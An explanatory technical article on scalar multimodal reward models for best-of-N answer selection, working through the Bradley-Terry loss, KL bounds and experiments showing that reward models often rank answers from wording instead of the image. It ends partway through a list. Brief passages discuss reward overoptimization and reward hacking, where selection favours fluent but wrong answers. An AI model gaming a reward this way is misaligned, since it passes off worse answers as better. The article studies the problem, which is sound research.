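# Scalar reward models as best-of-N selectors, and whether they use the image

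## What is a scalar reward model, and how does it choose among sampled answers?

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how good an answer is. AI developers use these estimates during training, to make another model's higher-rated answers more likely, and after training, to pick one answer out of several. A scalar reward model gives its estimate as a single number. When the question is about a picture, the model takes the image, the question and one answer as input and outputs a score such as 1.2.

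People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on an absolute scale, so developers train reward models on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same question about the same image, with one marked as better. The marks come from human annotators or, very often, from another AI model.

The simplest way to use the trained reward model is best-of-N selection. A vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and writes text, produces N different answers to one question. The reward model scores each answer, and the user gets the one with the highest score. As a running example, suppose the image is a photograph of a street crossing where the traffic light is red, and the question is "What colour is the traffic light?"

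### From writing words to giving a score

Most multimodal reward models begin as ordinary vision-language models. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba Cloud. The model's visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of features, one per patch. A small adapter converts these into "visual tokens", which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. At every position the language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the input up to that point. The last layer normally turns this hidden state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

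To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with a linear layer that has one output. If $h$ is the hidden state, the score is $r = w \cdot h + b$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Wang and colleagues take $h$ at the answer's last token, after the network has processed the image, the question and the whole answer. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, average the hidden states of all tokens instead. The choice seems to matter little. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, tried both in their own reward model and got average accuracies of 64.8% and 64.6% over six benchmarks.

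For the image, the choice of which parts of the network to train probably matters more. Both the Skywork and the InternLM teams froze the visual encoder, and Zang and colleagues froze the adapter as well. Preference training can therefore change only how the later layers use what the encoder extracts from an image, and those layers cannot recover details that the encoder loses.

These two openly available models, each with about 7 billion parameters, are the scalar baselines in Yang and colleagues' comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained Skywork-VL Reward on about 190,000 preference pairs, roughly 70% of which include images. On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 comparisons of answers about images, they measured an overall accuracy of 73.1% for Skywork-VL Reward and 66.3% for the InternLM model. Skywork-VL Reward was more accurate on hallucination (statements about things the image does not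 show), at 80.0% versus 65.3%, but less accurate on general questions, at 66.0% versus 80.3%.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard training objective comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a strength $e^{r}$, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a question about an image, the loss on one preference pair is

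$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^{+}) - r(v,q,a^{-})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model, $v$ the image, $q$ the question, $a^{+}$ the answer marked as better and $a^{-}$ the other answer. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any difference in scores into a probability, and the logarithm is natural. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

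In the crossing example, suppose the reward model gives "The light is red" a score of 1.2 and "The light is green" a score of 0.4, and an annotator has marked "red" as better. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's choice. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 31% and the loss would rise to about 1.17. Equal scores would give a probability of 50% and a loss of about 0.69.

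The usual measure of a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. It ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

### Why only the order within one question matters

Add 5 to both scores in the example. They become 6.2 and 5.4, the difference is still 0.8 and the loss is still 0.37. The same holds for any amount $c(v,q)$ that depends on the image and the question and not on the answer:

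$$[r(v,q,a^{+}) + c(v,q)] - [r(v,q,a^{-}) + c(v,q)] = r(v,q,a^{+}) - r(v,q,a^{-})$$

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that, for text prompts, such a shift does not change any comparison within a prompt, the pairwise accuracy or the best-of-N choice. The same argument applies to prompts with images, because an image is part of the prompt.

A high score does not guarantee a good answer. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) point out that best-of-N may return the least bad of N poor answers, because the loss never sets a score above which an answer is acceptable. In their text-only experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that passed as acceptable more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting annotators reject all the answers on offer and setting the reward of that option to zero, so that a positive score means "good enough".

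The shift does matter when someone compares scores between questions. Zang and colleagues do this to find faulty examples in training data, using low scores, and report that it works well, although the loss doesn't guarantee that it will. Trained models still seem to learn some useful information about how answers to different questions compare. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top 30% of answers across many prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the helpfulness of the selected set for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Best-of-N doesn't use that information, because its candidates (the N sampled answers) all belong to one question.

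### Best-of-N on four candidates

With N = 4, the procedure for the crossing runs as follows.

1. The vision-language model gets the photograph and the question and writes four answers independently. Sampling is random, so the answers can differ.
2. The reward model scores each answer on its own: "The light is red" gets 1.2, "The light is green" 0.4, "The light is amber" −0.3 and "There is no traffic light" −1.1.
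3. A program returns the answer with the highest score, "The light is red".

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the weights of either model. It can only return one of the sampled answers, so if all four are wrong, the user gets a wrong answer however good the reward model is.

Selection makes high-scoring answers more frequent. If the vision-language model writes the top-scoring answer with probability $p$, best-of-N returns it with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A top-scoring answer that appears in 10% of samples is returned 34% of the time at N = 4 and 81% of the time at N = 16. The same is true of a wrong answer if the reward model scores it highest.

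### How far selection moves the output

The usual measure of how much selection changes the distribution of answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-N selection to its probability under plain sampling, with each answer weighted by its probability under selection. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when selection leaves every answer's probability unchanged.

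For years, papers gave the divergence for best-of-N as exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. The bound is about 0.6 nats at N = 4, 1.8 at N = 16 and 3.2 at N = 64. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

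The formula is close to exact when no single answer is likely enough to turn up twice among the N samples. Long image descriptions should usually meet that condition. Short answers such as "red" or "green" will not, and for them the actual movement can be much smaller than the formula gives.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer scores higher than a single ordinary sample at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. The scores come from the same reward function that selected the answer, and a higher score need not mean a better answer.

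Best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation because the KL bound grows with the logarithm of N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning (training a model directly to raise its reward) could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-N would need around 60,000 samples to get that far. Mild optimisation can still do harm when the score is systematically wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how optimising an imperfect reward too hard lowers the quality it stands for. The KL bound holds for any scoring function, including one that never receives the image, so it cannot be used to tell good selection from bad.

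### Measuring best-of-N from a fixed sample

Researchers usually want to know how quality changes with N. They can run best-of-N many times for each N and average the results, but every run requires N new answers. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, describes a method that requires fewer answers. It samples M answers once, finds the reward model's top choice in every possible subset of N answers, and averages the quality of those choices.

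Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the M answers from the lowest reward score to the highest. The answer at rank $i$ wins a subset exactly when the other N−1 members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it, so its share of the wins is

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the answers' true quality. It is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated draws equals the real value.

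In the example of the four candidates above, a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0. For N = 2, the weights from the lowest rank to the highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The correct answer, "red", has the top rank, so the estimated accuracy of best-of-2 is 0.5. The estimate is 0.25 for N = 1, 0.75 for N = 3 and 1 for N = 4.

The true quality of a selected answer has to be measured with something other than the score used to select it. The WebGPT team used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, and found that it predicted human preferences well up to N = 64. They expected it to become too optimistic at larger N. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, analyse a related problem with judges whose scores vary from run to run. The highest observed score then tends to belong to an answer that was scored too high by chance, so the apparent reward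 can rise with N even when all the candidates are equally good. They propose scoring each candidate several times, selecting on all but one of the scores and evaluating on the one left out. They add that tied answers must share their weights equally, since otherwise the selection depends on the order in which the answers are stored.

### Three designs

A reward model with a linear head scores one answer at a time, so an answer's score does not depend on the other candidates. For N candidates, the model runs N times and processes the same image each time.

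A judge model is a general vision-language model that keeps its word-predicting layer. When prompted to compare or grade answers, it writes its verdict as text, sometimes after some reasoning. It needs no special training and can give reasons that a person can read. It is slower than a scalar reward model because it generates the verdict token by token, and comparing many candidates two at a time takes many calls.

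Yang and colleagues built a third kind, which scores all N answers in one pass. They place the image, the question and all the answers in a single sequence with a separator between answers, and take a score from the hidden state at the end of each answer. The loss is a cross-entropy over the N scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

For N = 2 this reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. Each answer's score can depend on the answers before it but not on those after it, so the order of the candidates could bias the result. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to counter this bias.

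When both methods started from Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and trained on the same 73,000 examples, joint scoring reached an average accuracy of 64.8%, against 54.0% for one-at-a-time scoring. Starting from Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and one-at-a-time scoring did better on all three benchmarks of image pairs. The gain in accuracy therefore depends heavily on the base model. The gain in speed is more dependable. With four candidates, joint scoring was about twice as fast on image questions and up to 3.9 times as fast on video, where the visual input makes up most of the sequence. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy only up to N = 4, and their model outputs scores without explanations.

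The best design for choosing answers depends on the test. The strongest joint scorer beat OpenAI's GPT-5, prompted as a judge, by 82.2% to 75.0% on VL-RewardBench. GPT-5 won by 87.1% to 62.5% at finding the answer that human annotators had ranked first among four answers about an image. The second result needs some caution because GPT-5 was also one of the eight models that had written the answers.

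### Visual grounding

None of these designs guarantees that the image influences the choice. Visual grounding is the degree to which a score correctly depends on what the image shows. If we keep the question and the four candidates but replace the image with one taken a minute later, when the light is green, the correct answer changes from "The light is red" to "The light is green". A grounded reward model has to reverse the order of these two answers.

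Suppose that with the new photograph all four scores go up by 5. The image has plainly affected the numbers, but the ranking is the same as before and best-of-4 still returns "The light is red". This is an image-blind ordering: the order of the answers stays the same whatever the image is. It arises whenever the score splits into two parts,

$$r(v,q,a) = c(v,q) + s(q,a)$$

where the image enters only through the shift $c$, which selection cancels. Checking whether a score changes when the image changes is therefore too weak a test of grounding. The difference between two answers' scores has to change, and in the right direction. (A model that scored "red" higher for every dark photograph would also depend on the image, without being grounded.)

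In this toy case, "green" has the second-highest rank, so with the new photograph the subset estimator gives an accuracy of 0.25 at N = 1, 0.33 at N = 2, 0.25 at N = 3 and 0 at N = 4. With the first photograph, the estimate at N = 4 was 1. A test set of only crossings with red lights would not reveal the problem, because the model could score every pair correctly from the wording alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) call this a text-only shortcut in *The Devil Is in the Details*.

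## How can a reward model that ignores the image still rank answers well?

A reward model can rank answers well without the image when the wording often indicates which answer the annotator preferred. If two answers disagree about the colour of the light at a street crossing, one may also go off topic, contradict itself or mention something rarely found at crossings. A model that relies on these signs picks the preferred answer whenever they match the annotator's choice, and pairwise accuracy counts those pairs as correct even though the model ignored the image.

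### The best possible accuracy without the image

Write $t$ for the text of a pair (the question and both answers) and $p(t)$ for the probability, given only that text, that the annotator preferred the first answer. A scorer that never uses the image has to put the two answers in the same order every time the text $t$ comes up. If it ranks the first answer higher, it is right with probability $p(t)$, and otherwise with probability $1-p(t)$. The best it can do is to favour the more probable winner every time, which gives an accuracy of

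$$A_{\text{blind}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(p(t),\,1-p(t)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test pairs. A scalar reward model may fall a little short of this because it scores each answer separately. If annotators tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers reproduce all three preferences.

The limit depends on how many pairs the wording settles. Take an invented test set of 100 pairs. In 80 of them the wording points to the preferred answer with 95% reliability, and in the other 20 it gives no information, so a blind scorer can only guess. Its expected accuracy is

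$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

If the proportions are reversed, the same scorer gets $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.59$, although only the test set has changed.

In the 86% case, even a perfect reward model could gain only 14 points by using the image, ten from the 20 uninformative pairs and four from pairs where the wording favors the worse answer. Annotation errors lower the highest accuracy any scorer can reach, so the real gap could be smaller. The text-only scorers that Li, Wen and colleagues trained reached similar accuracy, all exceeding 85% on test data built like their training data.

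The training loss has a similar limit. If $Y$ is the annotator's choice, $T$ the text and $V$ the image, the lowest average Bradley-Terry loss that a blind scorer can reach is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid T)$, the uncertainty about the choice that remains given the text. With the image, the limit drops to $H(Y \mid T, V)$, so using the image can reduce the loss below that of the best blind scorer by at most the difference between the two.

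A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69, and a model that always identifies the preferred answer can approach zero. In the invented set with 80 settled pairs, the best blind scorer reaches about 0.30, so the wording alone removes 57% of the initial loss. With the proportions reversed, the best blind loss is 0.59 and the wording removes only 14%, so training can reduce the loss much further by using the image.

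### What the wording gives away

Length is the easiest cue to measure. Li, Wen and colleagues counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three sets of preference pairs. The share was 67.8% in RLHF-V, where people corrected errors in a model's answers, and 59.8% in VLFeedback, where GPT-4V (an OpenAI model that accepts images) rated the answers. It was 31.5% in POVID, whose creators made the worse answers by inserting hallucinations into good ones. A scorer that always picks the longer answer would be right on about two thirds of the RLHF-V pairs and fewer than a third of the POVID pairs, without reading the answers or looking at the image.

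Length explains only part of what text-only scorers learn. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the longer and the shorter answer won equally often, the accuracy of their text-only scorers fell only slightly.

The POVID answers contain a subtler cue: inserting a hallucination often adds description that the question didn't ask for, so a reward model can learn that unrequested description marks the worse answer. When Li, Wen and colleagues slightly modified both answers in one such example, neither the text-only scorer nor the reward model trained with images scored the better answer higher. One example can't show how common this is, but it does show that spotting a hallucination, an apparently visual judgement, can rest on style.

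Other cues hold well beyond one dataset because some things are more common than others. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) compared a vision-language model's word predictions with and without the image in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*. The model could predict prepositions and conjunctions equally well either way. Without the image, it could also complete "Peanut bu" and, once a caption had mentioned enough objects, guess that the room was a kitchen.

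The same knowledge also produces errors. In one of their examples, the model gave a high probability to "fridge" when the photograph showed a toaster. A reward model that ranks answers by plausibility would make the same mistake, though "fridge" would be correct in many other kitchens. Such a model can therefore be accurate on a fairly wide range of ordinary photographs without using the image.

Researchers on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, met this problem earlier. If nearly all the bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour. By 2018 and 2019 they were publishing methods to counter such language priors, and Li, Wen and colleagues build on that work. Reward models have another source of cues, because the wording of an answer can also reveal how it was produced.

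### Scores that change with the image while the order stays the same

A reward model that receives the image but scores answers as $c(v,q) + s(q,a)$ also has a pairwise accuracy of at most $A_{\text{blind}}$, because the image shifts the scores of all answers to a question equally and so doesn't affect their order. Preference training does not correct this, because the loss neither encourages a large shift $c$ nor removes one.

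The image can even change the difference between two scores without changing which answer scores higher. Suppose the score is $k(v,q)\,s(q,a)$, where $k$ is always positive, and $s$ is 0.8 higher for "red" than for "green". A dark photograph with $k = 0.5$ then gives a score difference of 0.4, and a bright one with $k = 2$ gives a difference of 1.6. The Bradley-Terry probability that "red" is the better answer is 60% for the dark photograph and 83% for the bright one, but "red" ranks first in both cases.

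For two answers to one question, it helps to split the lead of the first over the second into two parts:

$$r(v,q,a_1) - r(v,q,a_2) = b + d(v)$$

Here $b$ is the lead averaged over the images, which reflects a fixed preference for one wording, and $d(v)$ is the part that varies with the image. Suppose the model scores "red" 1.2 and "green" 0.4 for a photograph of a red light, and 5.9 and 5.7 for a photograph of a green light. From the first photograph to the second, the average of the two scores rises by 5, while the lead of "red" falls from 0.8 to 0.2. So $b$ is 0.5, and $d$ is +0.3 for the red light and −0.3 for the green one.

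This model detects the colour of the light and shifts the lead in the right direction. Best-of-N still returns "red" for both photographs because the model's preference for the wording is stronger than the visual signal. If $b$ were 0.2 and the visual signal stayed the same, the leads would be 0.5 and −0.1, and both choices would be correct. So a reward model may carry useful visual information that never affects its choices.

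Image use can also be real but too coarse. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, analyse a scorer trained to prefer an image's own caption to captions of other images. In the ideal case its score is, apart from a constant and a scaling factor,

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid v)}{p(a)}$$

which measures how much more probable the caption is for this image than for images in general. In their simplified model the accuracy of the caption cancels from this ratio and only its topic remains. Such a scorer would prefer "The light is red" to "The cake has three layers" for a crossing, and would reverse that order for a photograph of a cake. It could still give "The light is red" and "The light is green" the same score. Candidates for one question usually share a topic, so this kind of image use would do little for best-of-N.

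### Pairs whose correct answer changes with the image

A test can remove the advantage of wording by using every pair of answers twice, with two images that make different answers correct. For the crossing, "red" is correct for one photograph and "green" for the other. A blind scorer ranks the answers the same way both times, so it is right exactly once. Its accuracy over the whole test is therefore 50%, however much it has learned about wording. In the earlier notation, $p(t)$ is one half for every pair.

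A scorer that ignores the image gets 50% if both images occur equally often and it never gives both answers the same score. On a test with 80 red lights and 20 green ones, it could reach 80%. Ties lower the result because strict pairwise accuracy counts them as errors, but counting each tie as half correct brings it back to 50%.

Accuracy on such a test also gives a lower bound on how often the image decides the order correctly. Let $R$ be the share of questions where the model orders the answers correctly for both images, $W$ the share where it is wrong for both, and $M$ the share where it is right for only one. Then

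$$A = R + \tfrac{1}{2}M = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(R - W)$$

since the three shares add up to 1. An accuracy of 70% means that $R - W$ is 0.4, so the model follows the image correctly on at least 40% of the questions. No comparable conclusion follows from 70% on an ordinary test, where the wording may account for all of it.

A result near 50% is harder to interpret because a blind scorer and a random one can both produce it. The blind scorer scores 50% with $M = 1$, and a scorer that orders the answers at random for each image scores 50% with $R$ and $W$ both at 25%. If a test gives credit only when the scorer is right for both images, the blind scorer gets 0% and the random one gets 25%.

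Mixing the reversing pairs into a larger test hides most of the effect, so they need a separate score. If a scorer that ignores the image gets 95% of 900 other pairs right from the wording alone, and 50% of 100 reversing pairs, its overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

### What blind selection does to the chosen answers

Pairwise accuracy is measured on pairs of answers assembled for a test. In best-of-N, the candidates all come from one vision-language model, and their wording may relate to correctness differently. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much that can matter.

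Each candidate is correct with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The reward model picks a fluent candidate at random, or any candidate at random if none is fluent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that a simple score puts answers of very different quality, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, in the same equivalence class. Here all fluent answers belong to one such class.

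Suppose that 30% of correct answers and 60% of wrong answers are fluent. The overall share of fluent answers is then

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

Of the fluent answers, $0.18/0.42$, or about 43%, are correct. Of the others, $0.42/0.58$, or about 72%, are correct. The probability that none of the N candidates is fluent is $0.58^N$, so the accuracy of the selected answer is

$$A_N = \big(1 - 0.58^N\big)\,\frac{0.18}{0.42} + 0.58^N\,\frac{0.42}{0.58}$$

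At N = 1 this is 60%, as it should be. At N = 4, $0.58^4$ is about 0.11, so the accuracy is 46%. As N grows, a fluent candidate is almost always available and the accuracy approaches 43%.

Now exchange the two rates, so that 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones are fluent. The share of fluent answers becomes 0.48, of which $0.36/0.48 = 75\%$ are correct. Of the other answers, $0.24/0.52$, or about 46%, are correct. The formula becomes

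$$A_N = \big(1 - 0.52^N\big)\times 0.75 + 0.52^N\,\frac{0.24}{0.52}$$

and the accuracy rises to 73% at N = 4 and tends to 75%. The oracle, which finds a correct answer whenever there is one, reaches $1 - 0.4^N$.

| N | Wrong answers more often fluent | Correct answers more often fluent | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 53% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 | 46% | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 43% | 75% | 99.9% |
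| Limit | 43% | 75% | 100% |

The limits follow from Bayes' rule. Before selection, the odds of a correct answer are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If the answer is known to be fluent, these odds are multiplied by the fluency rate among correct answers divided by the rate among wrong ones. When 30% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones are fluent, the odds fall to 0.75, a 43% chance of being correct. When the rates are swapped, the odds rise to 3, a 75% chance. Selection therefore helps if fluency is more common among correct answers than wrong ones, and harms if it is less common. Adding candidates brings accuracy closer to the limit but doesn't change the limit. To reach 95% in this example, fluency would have to be almost 13 times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones.

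The same scorer has a pairwise accuracy of 35% in the harmful case and 65% in the helpful one, if we pair a random correct candidate with a random wrong one and count ties as half. A good result on answer pairs from another source is therefore weak evidence that a blind scorer will rank a particular model's candidates well.

Research on captioning gives some reason to expect the harmful case in practice. Favero and colleagues found that as LLaVA, an open vision-language model, wrote longer captions, the image had less influence on the next word, and that objects missing from the image were mentioned more often late in a caption. If a model makes its mistakes where it relies on what usually appears together, its wrong answers will sound plausible, and a scorer that ignores the image is likely to favour them. This is an inference from captioning errors. Correct answers about typical scenes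 also sound plausible, so favouring plausible answers probably helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to captions that a vision-language model had written for the same images. The two kinds of caption differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy. In every best-of-N test they ran, the reward model chose the captions with more hallucination, and its accuracy on the benchmark Multimodal RewardBench was 36%, below chance. The result shows the effect of misleading cues in training pairs. It doesn't prove that the reward model ignored the images, which it did receive as input.

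### Why training finds the wording first

Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that a model that receives the image may still rely on useful cues in the wording because they are easier to learn. An image contains shapes, textures and backgrounds, most of which have nothing to do with the question, while an answer is short and all of it concerns the question. In the crossing example, a model using a visual rule has to find a small lamp, identify its colour and compare that colour with a word in the answer. A rule about length or unrequested description requires none of those steps.

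The theory of unimodal bias makes this idea precise for linear networks with more than one kind of input. Its smallest case has one text feature $x_T$, one image feature $x_V$ and a target number $y$. The network processes the inputs in separate branches and adds the results:

$$\hat{y} = u_T w_T x_T + u_V w_V x_V$$

The calculation assumes squared error, gradient descent in very small steps, and initial weights that are close to zero and equal within each branch. Both features have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Let $s_T$ and $s_V$ be their covariances with the target, both positive, and $\rho$ their covariance with each other. If $m_T = u_T w_T$ and $m_V = u_V w_V$ are the total weights of the two branches, the image branch learns according to

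$$\frac{dm_V}{d\tau} = 2m_V\,\big(s_V - m_V - \rho\, m_T\big)$$

where $\tau$ is training time. The equation for the text branch is the same with $T$ and $V$ exchanged.

At the start both weights are tiny, so they grow exponentially, at rates $2s_T$ and $2s_V$. If the text feature has the larger covariance, its weight becomes substantial while the image weight is still negligible. The text weight then levels off near $s_T$, and the growth rate of the image weight drops to $2(s_V - \rho s_T)$. This is the covariance of the image feature with the part of the target that the text has not already explained. For very small initial weights, and as long as that rate is positive, the ratio of the two learning times is

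$$\frac{\tau_V}{\tau_T} = 1 + \frac{s_T - s_V}{s_V - \rho s_T}$$

With $s_T = 0.8$, $s_V = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the network takes 3.5 times as long to learn the image feature as to learn the text feature. In between, it predicts from text alone, although the image would improve its predictions. Covariance also depends on a feature's scale, so without the assumption of equal variances, the network could learn a faint visual detail after the text feature even if the visual detail were more reliable.

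The text-only phase also depends on the architecture. If both inputs share the outer weight, so that $\hat{y} = u(w_T x_T + w_V x_V)$, the two inner weights grow together and there is no text-only phase. In deeper linear networks, the phase lasts longer when the branches merge at a later layer. The bias can become permanent if the network has enough parameters to fit the training data without the slower input. The theory extends to some nonlinear networks.

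Multimodal reward models satisfy few of these assumptions. They are nonlinear, start from pretrained weights and train on the Bradley-Terry loss. A separate encoder processes the image, but the visual tokens then pass through many language-model layers together with the words. The theory makes it plausible that these models learn to use the text before the image, but it can't predict how long the text-only phase lasts or how much of the bias remains.

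With the Bradley-Terry loss, as in the linear case, pairs that the model already orders confidently have little further influence. If the preferred answer's score leads by $\Delta$, the size of the loss's derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 once the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 95%. In the invented set, learning the text cue this well cuts the influence of the 80 pairs it settles by a factor of ten. The 20 pairs on which the wording gives no help keep their full influence, so the model can still learn from them to use the image.

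Whether the pairs that general text patterns cannot rank teach the model to use the image depends on the rest of the training. In most preference data, each text occurs with only one image, so a large network that sees the data many times could memorise the preferred answers to these pairs from their wording. The loss would then approach zero without the model using the image. Li, Wen and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, which makes memorisation less likely but also leaves little time to learn visual features, which the model picks up more slowly.

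Li, Fan and colleagues analyze the case where only the network's final linear layer is trained. They prove, for their version of the loss with a fixed penalty on large weights, that the learned direction depends on the average difference between the features of better and worse answers, with each difference weighted by the probability that the model still gets that pair wrong. The formula treats visual and stylistic features the same way. If better answers are consistently shorter in the training pairs, features that track length can gain weight, just as features that track whether an object is present can.

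*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes networks' neglect of one of their inputs to neurons that mix features from several inputs in the layers that combine them, together with a general tendency of neural networks towards simple solutions. Both this and the difference in learning speed could contribute.

Li, Wen and colleagues varied how many sub-images their reward models could cut each picture into, since more sub-images make small details easier to detect. Accuracy stayed about the same on test data built like the training data. It generally rose on data built in other ways, except for models trained on VLFeedback, which already did fairly well on unfamiliar data. This fits the idea that models rely on the wording when visual details are hard to detect, but the gains were modest. Going from 6 to 12 sub-images barely reduced the gap in accuracy between pairs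 that a text-only scorer orders correctly and pairs that it gets wrong. Sharper images alone probably won't make a reward model use them if it can still learn to rank the training pairs from the wording, which is easier.

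## How much do trained reward models rely on the text alone?

A reward model trained with images can pick the preferred answer almost as often without them at test time, provided the test pairs resemble its training pairs. Li, Wen and colleagues found that removing the images lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across three preference datasets. When their models were given the images but ranked pairs from a different dataset, accuracy fell much further, especially on pairs that a text-only model also got wrong. Much of the ranking therefore probably depends on the wording. The models may still use the image, though, and part of the pattern could have other causes.

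### Three datasets, three reward models

Li, Wen and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They added a linear head, froze the visual encoder and trained the rest of the model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets, all containing questions about images and requests to describe them.

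| Dataset | Where the preference comes from | Training questions | Test questions | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V rated the answers | 79,258 | 1,000 | 4 |
| POVID | Hallucinations inserted into a good answer produce the worse one | 16,336 | 400 | 2 |
| RLHF-V | People corrected errors in a model's answer | 5,265 | 400 | 2 |

No image appears in both the training and the test part of a dataset. Testing each model on all three datasets gives nine accuracies, in percent:

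| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Average on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 53.9 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 71.3 |

Average accuracy is 91.4% in-distribution and 68.1% out-of-distribution. The gap is largest for the POVID model, which gets every POVID pair right but scores 47.8% on RLHF-V. With 400 test pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the RLHF-V score is indistinguishable from guessing, although Li, Wen and colleagues describe it as below random.

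Models trained on the other datasets recognise most of the hallucinations inserted in POVID, but the model trained on POVID learns little that helps it on the other datasets.

The drop in accuracy between datasets could have causes other than reliance on the wording. The datasets take their questions from different sources and define a better answer in different ways. A reward model that made good use of every image, but had also learned GPT-4V's preferences, would still lose accuracy on pairs that people had corrected by hand.

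### Removing the image

To isolate the role of the text, Li, Wen and colleagues removed the image during training, testing or both. All tests in this comparison are in-distribution.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
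| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The models trained and tested without images show that most of these pairs can be decided from the wording alone. This result describes the datasets and doesn't establish whether a model that has the images relies on the text, since that model might decide the same pairs by looking at the images, with equal accuracy.

The models trained with images and tested without them are more informative because they are the full reward models. Although they could learn from the images during training, they still rank 82.5% to 98.8% of the pairs correctly from the text alone, so they must have learned strong text cues. The 2.8-point loss may overstate what the image contributed, since these models never trained without one and part of the loss could come from the unfamiliar input.

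Even so, removing the image can change many rankings while lowering accuracy only slightly. On VLFeedback, the full model is wrong on 12.9% of pairs with the image and on 17.5% without it. Removing the image therefore changes the order of at least 4.6% of pairs, if every pair the model gets wrong with the image stays wrong without it, and at most 30.4%, if none do. The corresponding range for RLHF-V is 2.7% to 28.7%. The exact number is known only for POVID, where the model got all 400 pairs right with the image and five wrong without it, so the order changed on those five.

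Even the POVID result does not rule out that a model uses the image when it has one and falls back on the wording when it doesn't, since both would give the same answer on nearly every pair. Removing the image cannot create a conflict between the two, so to rule this out we would have to give the model an image that contradicts the text cue, such as the green light in the crossing example, and see which one it follows.

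In a conference lay summary of their work, Li, Wen and colleagues write that reward models judge mainly by text patterns, "ignoring visual information". The removal experiment supports the weaker claim that the models learn text cues even when trained with images, and that those cues are nearly sufficient on familiar data.

### When the text-only model is wrong

The other main evidence concerns unfamiliar data. Li, Wen and colleagues define a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) as follows.

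1. Train a standard reward model and a text-only one on the same dataset, starting from the same weights.
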